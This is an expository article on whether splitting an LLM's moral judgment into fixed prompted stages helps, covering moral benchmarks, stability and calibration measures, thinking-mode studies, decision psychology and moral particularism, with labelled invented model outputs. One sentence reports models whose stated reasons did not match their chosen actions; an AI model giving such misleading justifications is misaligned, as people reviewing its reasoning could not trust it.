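# Does splitting a moral judgment into fixed prompted stages help or hurt?

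## What is a staged moral judgment, and what is it compared with?

A staged moral judgment is a moral verdict that a large language model (a program trained to produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT) reaches through a fixed series of prompts instead of one. Each prompt covers part of the problem, such as the dangers of an action or how people have handled similar cases, and the last asks for a verdict that takes the parts together. The stages may help the model overlook less, but they may also lead it to a wrong answer, at greater expense, on a question it could have answered correctly with one prompt. To find out, researchers compare staged prompts with simpler ways of asking, usually on sets of moral questions that people have already answered.

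A home-care nurse learns that an elderly patient has stopped taking one of his medicines. He asks her not to tell his daughter, who manages his care. Should the nurse tell the daughter?

A model might give this single-prompt answer to the question (this output and the four after it are invented): "Not yet. He is an adult and the decision is his. She should find out why he stopped, explain what could happen, and urge him to talk to his doctor and his daughter himself."

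A staged pipeline puts the same case through several model calls, each made up of one prompt and its reply. This example uses four. The first prompt is only about risk, and the reply is, "Stopping a heart medicine suddenly could put him in hospital, and his daughter cannot watch for warning signs she knows nothing about." The second is about the benefit of keeping his secret, and the reply is, "He goes on trusting the nurse. If she tells, he may hide more from her next time." The third is about precedent, and the reply is, "Nurses normally keep a competent patient's confidence, except where silence puts someone in serious danger." The prompt for the last call, the synthesis stage, contains these three replies and a request for a verdict. The reply is, "Yes, she should tell the daughter. The danger is serious enough for the exception to apply."

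The verdicts differ because the risk stage's output included a detail that isn't in the case, that the medicine was for his heart, and the final verdict depends on it. This doesn't settle whether the pipeline did worse. If the medicine really was for his heart, many people would prefer the second answer.

### What each call sees

There are several other ways to ask a model the nurse's question, and they differ mainly in what text is in the model's context at each point.

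| Design | Calls | What each call sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | One | The case and the question. The verdict comes first. |
| Chain-of-thought | One | The case, the question and an instruction to reason first. The model's own reasoning is in view when it writes the verdict. |
| One prompt with a scaffold | One | The case and a list of headings: risk, benefit, precedent. Everything under the earlier headings is in view under the later ones. |
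| Separate calls in sequence | Four | Risk: the case. Benefit: the case and the risk text. Precedent: the case and both texts. Synthesis: all three texts, with or without the case. |
| Parallel roles with a synthesis stage | Four | Risk, benefit and precedent: the case alone. Synthesis: all three texts, with or without the case. |
| Multi-agent debate | Two or more per round | The case, plus some or all of what the other agents have answered so far. |

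A synthesis stage that sees the nurse's case again could notice that nobody mentioned a heart, but it has no way to check if it sees only the handoffs, the texts passed on by earlier stages. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes an early sequential pipeline with five steps. The model poses "what if" questions about a scenario, answers them, summarises whether the narrator did wrong, picks the best of several summaries, and uses that summary to choose among fixed answer options. The model does not see those options during the first step.

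In debate, by contrast, every agent (a separate instance of a model) answers the whole question, and none has an assigned role. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested two forms of debate in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. In the parallel protocol, the agents first answer independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's verdict and explanation and answers again. In the sequential protocol, the second agent sees the first agent's verdict before giving its own first answer. Both protocols stop when the agents agree or after four rounds.

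A pipeline differs from a single plain question in several ways. It names the considerations, here risk, benefit and precedent, which the model would otherwise have to think of itself. It divides the work into calls, so the model can write about risk without also having to settle the verdict. It also uses more computation, since four replies are longer than one. If the pipeline gives better verdicts, any of these differences could be the reason, but only the division into calls is specific to pipelines. One prompt with the same three headings would name the considerations without dividing the work. Asking the plain question four times and taking the majority verdict would keep only the four calls.

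Few experiments include both controls. With their simpler prompts, Ma and colleagues took the majority of five sampled answers, but their pipeline drew five responses at each of its five steps. None of their prompts without worked examples asked for the "what if" questions within a single call. Their comparison therefore does not show how much of any difference came from the questions themselves.

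### Tests that score the verdict

Defining improvement is also difficult. Most researchers measure it by agreement with people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 scored the models against a reference standard, ranging from the answers of paid online workers to those of experts. Research on prompting repeatedly uses four sources of such answers.

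ETHICS is the oldest of them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, assembled more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, duties, well-being and commonsense morality. An item from the part on duties gives a role, "I am a teacher at a high school", and asks whether a responsibility is reasonable. Giving students feedback is labeled reasonable and cooking their dinner unreasonable. They wanted clear cases, so they had several workers label each example and threw out those with low agreement. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum, and they kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The nurse's case would probably not have passed this filter.

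Moral Scenarios is one of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each item pairs two one-line stories and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In one item, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and in the suburbs in the second, so the correct option is "not wrong, wrong". Because both judgments must be correct, a model that judged each story correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 64% of the items right (0.8 × 0.8). Some stories also give too little detail to judge. Ma and colleagues give the example of a narrator who cut many of the children's hair last week and could be either a barber or a bully.

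The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" provides messier cases, in which people describe a conflict from their own lives and commenters vote on who was at fault. Suppose the nurse kept the secret and posted her story. Commenters could vote "You're the Asshole" to blame her, "Not the Asshole" to blame the other party, "Everyone Sucks Here" to blame everyone involved, or "No Assholes Here" to blame nobody. They could also vote INFO to ask for more information, such as what the medicine was for. In a real post, a man closed the door on an insurance salesman before the salesman could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven recorded votes blamed the salesman.

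That post is in *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which contains 32,766 anecdotes from the forum with 626,714 votes on them. In a second part of the dataset, paid annotators chose the less ethical of two actions. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Of the votes on the anecdotes, 54.4% blame the other party and only 4.8% blame everyone. The median anecdote has eight votes, while *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses only posts with at least 50 judgments. It also merges the verdicts into two, according to whether the narrator is at fault.

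ETHICS and Scruples have been public since 2020, so a current model may have seen the answers in training. Sachdeva and van Nuenen avoided this by using posts from the first three months of 2025, though this may not work for newer models trained on later text. They also did the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues by keeping the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. Both kinds of test are called tests of moral judgment, but a prompt design could easily do well on one and badly on the other. The four sources are also not independent, because Moral Scenarios includes questions from ETHICS, and Scruples consists of posts from the forum. A result that holds on two of them is therefore weaker confirmation than one that holds on two independent sources.

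### Predicting people or reasoning well

All these scores measure how well a model predicts what some group of people said. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this with mathematics. We wouldn't call a system good at arithmetic just because it perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions, since it would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes a number smaller.

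Snoswell and colleagues go further and doubt that there is a right answer to predict. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. Researchers can combine people's votes into one correct label, but different methods give different labels, with no reason to prefer one over another, and a population's combined verdicts may well contradict one another. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask a model to be reasonable, as people ask of each other. It should keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes.

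How much this damages the benchmarks depends on the item. A model that approves of letting students cheat is wrong, and Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for such extreme cases. So a pipeline that lowers accuracy on ETHICS has a real fault. But a pipeline that moves away from the Reddit majority on a post that split the commenters may just agree with the other commenters.

Their alternative is to break moral justification into steps and grade each step against expert humans. Kilov and colleagues do something close to this. They ask models and people to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a conclusion and name any missing information, and other people then compare the answers. They also warn that whoever writes a tidy case has already separated much of the relevant detail from the irrelevant. The nurse's case has this defect, since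 nearly every word of it is relevant. On a real visit she would also hear about irrelevant things, such as the neighbour's dog and the broken boiler. When Kilov and colleagues mixed irrelevant details like these with the relevant features, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant ones.

The largest attempt to grade reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria covering 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. To take invented examples from the nurse's case, an expert might give +3 for asking whether the patient understands what he is risking, and −3 for suggesting that she hide the pills in his food. A second language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a perfect score requires meeting all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. The verdict hardly affects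 the score; in a check on 30 cases, essays by experts who argued for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55.

Rubrics like this favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* also reports a score corrected for length. Joining three stage outputs into one answer would raise the uncorrected score even if the verdict stayed the same. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write the list of criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the human criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered 68–72%. Four much smaller models gained even more, from 53–58% to 81–86%. A model may therefore be able to think of a consideration that its answer leaves out, and asking for a list can bring it out without stages. Scores also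 depend heavily on how the rubrics are worded. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and rewriting those rubrics raised scores by 18.4 points on average.

Grading by general impression would be even worse. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models nearly always used the language of the highest stages of moral development, whatever the prompt, and that in some of them the stated reasons did not match the chosen action. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A pipeline's output looks much more like competence than a one-line verdict does, which is a reason to be careful with it.

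### Stability, calibration, auditability and cost

One kind of help that can be measured without knowing the correct verdict is stability, meaning that the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum, altered a trivial detail or retold the story from another point of view, and counted how often GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B changed their verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% of cases where the models disagreed with themselves when nothing had changed. Retelling the story changed 24.3%, well above that noise. Chance can enter a four-call pipeline at each call, so its noise must be measured separately before anyone calls it stable or unstable. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant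 Distractors?* (2026) leaves the story unchanged and puts unrelated material before it.

A model that called everything acceptable would be perfectly stable, so a good test of stability includes changes that should alter the verdict. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 pairs of nearly identical sentences for *ProMoral-Bench*, which compares ten prompt designs. In half of the pairs, the verdict should change, as when putting shampoo in someone's coffee becomes putting sugar in it.

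Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

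Here *N* is the number of verdicts, and *n*, acc and conf are the size, accuracy and average confidence of group *b*. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. It attaches a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, so the gap is 0.15. It attaches 0.6 to the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfect ECE is zero, but a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence helps tell safe verdicts from doubtful ones. This model was right 71 times in all, so if it had attached 0.71 to every verdict, its ECE would have been zero even though its confidence would have been the same for right and wrong verdicts.

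In moral cases "right" again means agreement with a label, and confidence is ambiguous too. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.5 might mean an even chance that everybody blames the narrator, or certainty that half of them do. The nurse needs more information in the first case, but it may not help her in the second.

The most obvious advantage of pipelines is that they are easier to audit. Anyone reading the four outputs can find where the heart medicine came in. But the verdict may not depend on the text before it. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among the 69 they examined that tested whether a model's justifications were the actual grounds of its verdicts. Separate calls make this simple to test. A researcher can replace the risk text with one about a vitamin tablet, run the synthesis stage again, and see whether the verdict changes.

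Staged designs can use many more tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, a role prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, used 572 tokens per example on average. Their version of the thought-experiment design used 12,487, about 22 times as many. Calls in sequence also take longer, because each has to finish before the next can start, but risk, benefit and precedent stages that see only the case can run at the same time.

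## Why expect splitting a moral judgment to help, or to hurt?

The case for splitting a judgment comes from people who have to make many of them, such as doctors and army recruiters. They can easily leave something out, and a fixed list of questions is an easy way to guard against that. A well-known list in hospital ethics is the four-topics method, which Albert Jonsen, Mark Siegler and William Winslade presented in their handbook *Clinical Ethics* (1982). The people discussing a case first collect its facts under four headings. "Medical indications" covers the diagnosis and what treatment could achieve. "Patient preferences" covers what the patient wants and whether he is competent to decide. "Quality of life" covers how he would live with or without the treatment. "Contextual features" covers everything else that bears on the decision, such as family, money and the law.

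In the nurse's case, the form would have an easily noticed gap under the first heading, where the name of the medicine should be. The risk stage in the invented pipeline filled that gap with a heart medicine. The last heading would prompt people to ask whether the daughter, who manages her father's care, has any legal authority to decide for him, a question missing from all the invented replies. The method only makes sure that people have looked at all four topics. It has no scores and no rule for combining them.

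A list like this doesn't need separate calls, though. Zhu and Lazar's models covered more of the philosophers' criteria when the prompt asked for a list, and one prompt can include four headings. The argument for separate calls concerns the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence the ratings of particular qualities. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, give the example of investors who are tempted to rate a company's managers favourably after seeing an impressive product demonstration. Such impressions form early, on little evidence, and change slowly.

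### Separate ratings before an overall view

Their remedy is the mediating assessments protocol. Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a competitor. The board first lists a few important attributes, such as the quality of the other firm's managers, starting with any that could alone rule out the deal. A team then writes a chapter on each attribute, ending with a rating of how strongly the evidence favors or weighs against the purchase, regardless of how important the attribute is. Each rating must be based only on the facts in its chapter. Kahneman and colleagues prefer numbers to words for the ratings, because one reader may take "strong" as praise and another as a sign of doubt.

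The board goes through the chapters in turn and accepts or changes each rating. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole at this stage, unless a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud ends the discussion. Once all the ratings are complete, the members see them together, discuss the purchase and vote. No formula turns the ratings into a decision. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because the criteria may interact. They want members to use their intuition, but late in the process. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

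Among prompt designs, parallel roles with a synthesis stage come closest to this, because no early stage receives another's output. But each parallel stage still receives the whole case. If that includes the patient's request for secrecy, the model may describe the danger in a way that fits the answer the whole story suggests. If the same model writes every stage, the stages may also share the same slant.

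The best evidence that separate ratings help people comes from hiring. In 1956, while serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their performance poorly. He replaced these ratings with separate scores on six attributes, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the intuitive ratings had. Interviewers' intuitive predictions were also useful when made after scoring the attributes, and combining them with the average worked best. Kahneman and colleagues add that dozens of studies have since found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones. They have much less evidence for the protocol itself, mainly the impressions of one venture capital firm. Its members said the protocol saved time, and they thought it had led to better decisions on several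 investments.

These results may not fully apply to the nurse's case. A structured interviewer also asks about the same attributes every time and scores them on set scales, so the gain may come from those practices rather than from keeping the scores apart. The army could also check later how each recruit turned out, whereas the patient's outcome won't show whether the nurse was right to tell, because keeping a secret can be right and still end badly. The hiring results therefore carry over best to the factual parts of a moral case, such as how likely the patient is to end up in hospital.

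Consistency is another possible gain. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from a later book co-written by Kahneman and Sibony, describes the protocol's primary objective as reducing noise, or random scatter in judgments. According to Kahneman and colleagues, professionals who do the same job in the same company often differ by 50% or more in their evaluations. A pipeline might reduce such scatter by asking the same questions every time, or increase it by letting random variation enter at four calls instead of one.

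### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Breaking a choice into parts can also make it worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Each student tasted five jams, which the experimenters had picked to range from good to bad, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The second group's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.11, or close to none, for the students who had analysed the jams.

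Their second study is more like a pipeline. In it, 243 students chose college courses, some after giving reasons and others after rating how much all the information about every course influenced them. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, note that rating everything hurt the choices more than giving reasons did.

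Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each effect. People who look for reasons may base their choice on poor criteria. People who rate every attribute find something good and something bad in each option, so the options come to look alike. A pipeline could also make different cases look alike if it wrote a paragraph of risks and a paragraph of benefits for every lie, whether the lie saved a life or avoided a minor inconvenience.

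The jam result is less secure than its fame suggests. Most of the students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, and The MIT Press Reader suggests that they may have mixed up the tastes by then. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, though five people are too few to show much. Some students may also have expected the experimenters to check their ratings against their reasons, and tried to make them match. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

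Thorsteinson and Withrow tried a similar comparison with 153 students and descriptions of four apartments. Spending four minutes listing reasons did not significantly change the ratings. In a second experiment, people who had a memory aid decided better than people who deliberated without one. Deliberation may therefore go wrong partly because people forget details of the case, which is less of a problem for a model with the whole case in its prompt. A related theory holds that people choose better when something distracts them from a complex decision. An experiment with almost 400 participants did not support it, as about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had thought about it.

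In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found in a laboratory study that explicit reasoning made judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. A moral case can involve both kinds of task. Listing everyone a decision affects seems analytic, while recognizing that a remark was cruel seems intuitive.

It is less clear whether the cause of the harm in people also exists in models. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) note that people who describe a face from memory then remember it less well. A face or the taste of jam has to be put into words, but a written moral case is already in words. There is also some doubt that people can't get at their real reasons. In the five studies of *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants were often highly accurate about how they had made a choice,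 though they gave their accounts afterwards, so doing so could not have harmed the choice. The flattening of differences doesn't depend on taste or memory, so it is the likelier problem for a pipeline. False confidence is another. Sieck (1999) reports a study by Wilson and LaFleur in which people who analysed their reasons for acting predicted their own behaviour less accurately and with more confidence.

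### When one consideration changes another

Philosophers object that the considerations in a case may not have separate weights for the stages to find, which would be a problem even for a judge with a perfect memory and no biases. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, calls it the holism of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he says that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against the act. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, and that normally counts in favor of doing it, but Dancy thinks it doesn't when the brow belongs to a torturer sweating over his work. He means that the kindness has no weight in this case, not that the torture outweighs it.

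Some features of a situation matter only because they let other features count as reasons. A promise to do something is a reason to do it, but perhaps not if someone forced you to make it. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabling condition, because it lets the promise count without being a second reason to keep your word. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a stronger one if the mood is too gloomy, and no reason at all if the remark would offend.

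Dancy compares judging a feature's contribution as if nothing else were relevant to judging what one footballer did for his team's win by imagining the match with no other players on the field. A risk stage with instructions to consider risk alone has much the same problem. Holism therefore conflicts directly with the argument from the halo effect, because the protocol is meant to keep the rating of each attribute independent of the others. If Dancy is right, nobody can correctly rate the kindness of wiping the brow without knowing whose brow it is, and what looks like a halo effect may be good judgment.

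Holism doesn't rule out a checklist, however. Dancy accepts that experience of other cases tells us what to look out for, but not that something must matter in this case because it mattered in another. A precedent stage could respect this by giving the next stage questions to consider instead of weights. Dancy also concedes that special pleading is a real worry, since people can always find some difference between what they want to do and a plain duty. The narrators on the Reddit forum can easily do this, and always prompting a model to consider harm to the other person might make it harder for them to win over.

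A fixed list should also make a judge easier to predict. Dancy, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles*, answers that we can by and large rely on people to do what is right without any principles to tell us what they will do. His answer is less reassuring for a pipeline, because we have much longer experience of people than of any language model.

Those who believe in moral principles have a better reply to holism itself. They say that features may well change one another's force, but in regular ways. Perhaps only a limited number of conditions cancel a reason or allow it to count, in which case a prompt could include them. Dancy doubts that the list of exceptions would ever end, and he holds that no list could give the rule by which reasons add up to a verdict. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that someone who denies that there are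 rules either for when a feature counts as a reason or for how reasons combine can no longer explain what it means for a feature to count in favour of an act. In a pipeline, the early stages identify the reasons and the synthesis stage combines them. If Dancy is right, no prompt can spell out how to do either, but a model might still judge cases well without a formula, as he thinks people do.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, disputes the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of what each factor contributes. Philosophers often rely on this assumption when they compare two cases that differ in only one factor, find that one act is worse, and conclude that the factor makes the same difference everywhere. Kagan calls these "contrast arguments". In many pairs of cases, for example, killing someone seems worse than letting him die. But if he is trying to kill you, it may make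 no difference whether you push him into a pit or fail to warn him that it is there. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces the general warning against adding up parts to G. E. Moore (1903), and its examples include a disgusting dish made of tasty ingredients.

An invented example shows what this could do to a pipeline. Suppose the patient is competent and refuses his medicine, and the nurse can either hide it in his food or keep trying to persuade him. One stage scores how much good each act would probably do him, another scores the act's danger as a negative number, and the synthesis stage adds the two scores.

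| Act | Benefit | Risk | Sum | Sum if the breach of consent cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the medicine in his food | +8 | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| Keep trying to persuade him | +5 | −2 | +3 | +3 |

Hiding the medicine has the higher benefit because persuasion may fail. But if a good he has refused doesn't count in favour of forcing it on him, the benefit of hiding drops from 8 to 0, its total falls to −3, and persuasion ranks above it, even though neither stage was wrong about the facts.

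A third stage that subtracts a fixed penalty for ignoring his refusal would not fix this. A penalty of 4 lowers hiding to +1, below persuasion. But if the medicine did twice as much good, hiding would score 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and persuasion 10 − 2 = 8, so hiding would again score higher. With a larger penalty, the same thing would happen once the medicine did enough good. If the refusal instead cancels the benefit, hiding stays at −3 however good the medicine is. Someone who thinks that enough benefit can justify overriding a refusal will prefer the penalty. The choice between adding and cancelling is therefore a moral one, and the pipeline's designer makes it before running any case.

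In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz holds that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, and he starts from whatever has value in itself. A defender of addition might say that the thing of value here is health that the patient accepts, rather than health alone, so hiding the medicine scores zero for benefit from the start. This keeps the sum, but the stages are no longer separate, because the benefit stage now has to judge consent as well. The army's simple average shows that addition can also work well in practice. But in moral cases the pipeline's mistakes would be systematic, because it would go wrong every time one consideration cancels or reverses another.

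Other considerations besides consent have no natural place under risk or benefit. Dancy's discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the basic duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed in 1930. Acting for the best and not causing harm fit under the two headings, but being just and keeping promises fit only if someone translates them into consequences. The invented benefit stage turned the patient's request for secrecy into a prediction, "He goes on trusting the nurse". If he were never going to find out, his trust would not depend on her silence, but he would still have asked her not to tell. Fairness is no easier to translate, because a nurse who keeps her rich patients' secrets and reveals her poor patients' secrets may do no more harm in total than a nurse who treats them alike. The precedent stage did at least mention a duty of confidence, and the four-topics method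 gives the patient's wishes their own heading.

### What can the last stage put back?

The synthesis stage could restore what the separate stages left out, but not if it receives only their scores. The scores for hiding the medicine, +8 and −3, don't show that the patient refused. A written summary may also omit the refusal, since "he would get his medicine every day" adequately describes the benefit without it. A handoff can lose other facts in the same way. The benefit stage could pass on a condition, such as "a large benefit, if he agrees to it", but then its prompt would have to ask what would cancel the benefit, and the model would have to think about more than benefit to answer.

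If the synthesis stage is given the whole case, the model can pick up the refusal there. It could also have done so in a single prompt, so the earlier stages need another justification. They may have raised something the last call would have missed, although a single prompt with the same headings might have raised it too. They may have described the danger before any verdict could influence the description, which is the one advantage that needs separate calls. But they may also have added a mistake, such as the heart medicine, that the last call now has to catch.

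In most of the human methods, the final judge sees everything. The board has the chapters as well as the ratings, and the people who use the four topics go through all four themselves. The exception is the army's average, which used only the six scores and still beat the old interviews. But the best predictions combined that average with a later judgment by the interviewer, who had met the recruit.

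## Does reasoning before the verdict change a model's moral judgment?

Many current models can reason at length before they answer. If such a model gets the nurse's whole case in one prompt, its reasoning may cover the danger to the patient, his wish for secrecy, the usual duty of confidence and the fact that nobody has named the medicine. The model has no handoffs between stages where information could be lost. A staged pipeline has to improve on this answer, and how much better it can do depends partly on what the reasoning has already changed.

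Providers often let users turn this reasoning, or "thinking", on and off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

### Five models with thinking on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios in both modes. The scenarios ranged from trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, to predictive policing and the rationing of care in a pandemic. Madur asked for a yes-or-no judgment, a short explanation and a label for the ethical framework behind the judgment, such as utilitarian (judging an act by its consequences) or deontological (judging it by duties and rules). Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

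| Model | Average reasoning tokens with thinking on | Verdicts that changed | Framework labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed. The two models that reasoned most also changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed more than Gemini while using about a sixth as much reasoning. Gemini's thinking can't be fully turned off, so its row compares a little reasoning with slightly more. The models are hard to compare because the amount of reasoning differs 80-fold across the table. Claude could use up to 1,024 tokens but averaged 33, a sentence or two, so its 1% change rate is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

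Some of these changes are noise. When a model answered the same prompt three times in the same mode, its answers disagreed on the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and on the framework label in 4 to 22. Taking the majority answer removes only part of this noise. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the framework label more often than the verdict. But the labels also vary more than the verdicts when the mode stays the same, perhaps because the model chooses among six labels but only two verdicts.

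Thinking did not make the models agree more overall. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *D*ₑ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it.

This average includes 79 easy scenarios, on which all five models gave the same verdict without thinking. At least one model disagreed on the other 21, which included torture to find a ticking bomb and gene editing of embryos. A 4–1 split leaves six of the ten pairs of models in agreement, and a 3–2 split leaves four. On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed without thinking and 6.7 with it. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

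Part of this rise in agreement may come from how Madur picked the cases rather than from reasoning helping models converge on hard ones. The 21 scenarios are the ones on which the models disagreed without thinking. Some of that disagreement was probably luck, so running the scenarios again without thinking might also have raised agreement. Agreement fell on the 79 unanimous scenarios, where one model broke away in four cases with thinking. Across all the scenarios, pairs of models agreed about 90% of the time without thinking and 91% with it.

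The statistical support is also weak. If thinking had no effect, a rise in agreement as large as the one on the disputed scenarios would have a probability of 0.026. But Madur made about 20 comparisons, and a common correction for that many would require a probability below 0.0025. The scenarios also had no correct answers, so the five models may have agreed more on a worse verdict.

Consistency is easier to judge than accuracy when there are no correct answers. Madur included ten sets of three stories that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdicts varied within three of the ten sets without thinking and within one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two sets to one, and no model got worse. This is encouraging, but the improvements add up to only four sets. On ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each became less consistent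 with thinking, going from no mismatches to one.

### How much do verdicts change for other reasons?

The format of the question can matter more than switching thinking on or off did in Madur's study. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose retellings of Reddit posts changed 24.3% of verdicts, also tested changes to the instructions alone. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that tells the model how to behave, changed 22.5%.

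In the larger sample of 1,200 posts and altered versions, models found everyone or no one at fault more often when they explained first (20.5% of answers) than when they gave the verdict first (15.2%). Every pipeline writes something before its verdict, so it could produce the same shift just by delaying the verdict, whatever its stages contain.

All four models changed more verdicts under the new order than they did by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13%, while its three identical runs disagreed on 6.2% of posts. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 30% and 9.8%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the two figures come from different sets of posts. The chance figures come from the full set, where models mostly blame the other party, their most stable verdict. The 100 posts used to test the new order have equal numbers of four verdicts, including "no one at fault", which changed six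 times as often as "other at fault" when the posts were reworded.

A small change in wording can change such a verdict. In one post, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question about whether he was to blame, three models blamed him.

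Without instructions to judge, the models mostly gave supportive advice. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of their answers, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21% of their answers to the unaltered posts. Another model turned this advice into verdicts, and two people doing the same conversion agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the difference may come from this step.

Models built to reason at length were not clearly steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed. For the ordinary models, switching between any two of the structured formats changed 22–28% of verdicts. On posts where a model checked its own conclusion in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, against 76.2% on posts with no checks. Checking may not have caused the disagreement,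 because when one model checked itself on a post, others usually did too, which suggests that the post was difficult.

Any gain from staging has to be larger than these effects. An invented example shows what chance alone can do. A researcher runs one prompt twice on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the two runs disagree on eight. On each of the eight, one run matches the label and the other doesn't. If chance decides which, the probability that one run beats the other by at least four points is

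$$2 \times \frac{\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8} = \frac{74}{256} \approx 0.29$$

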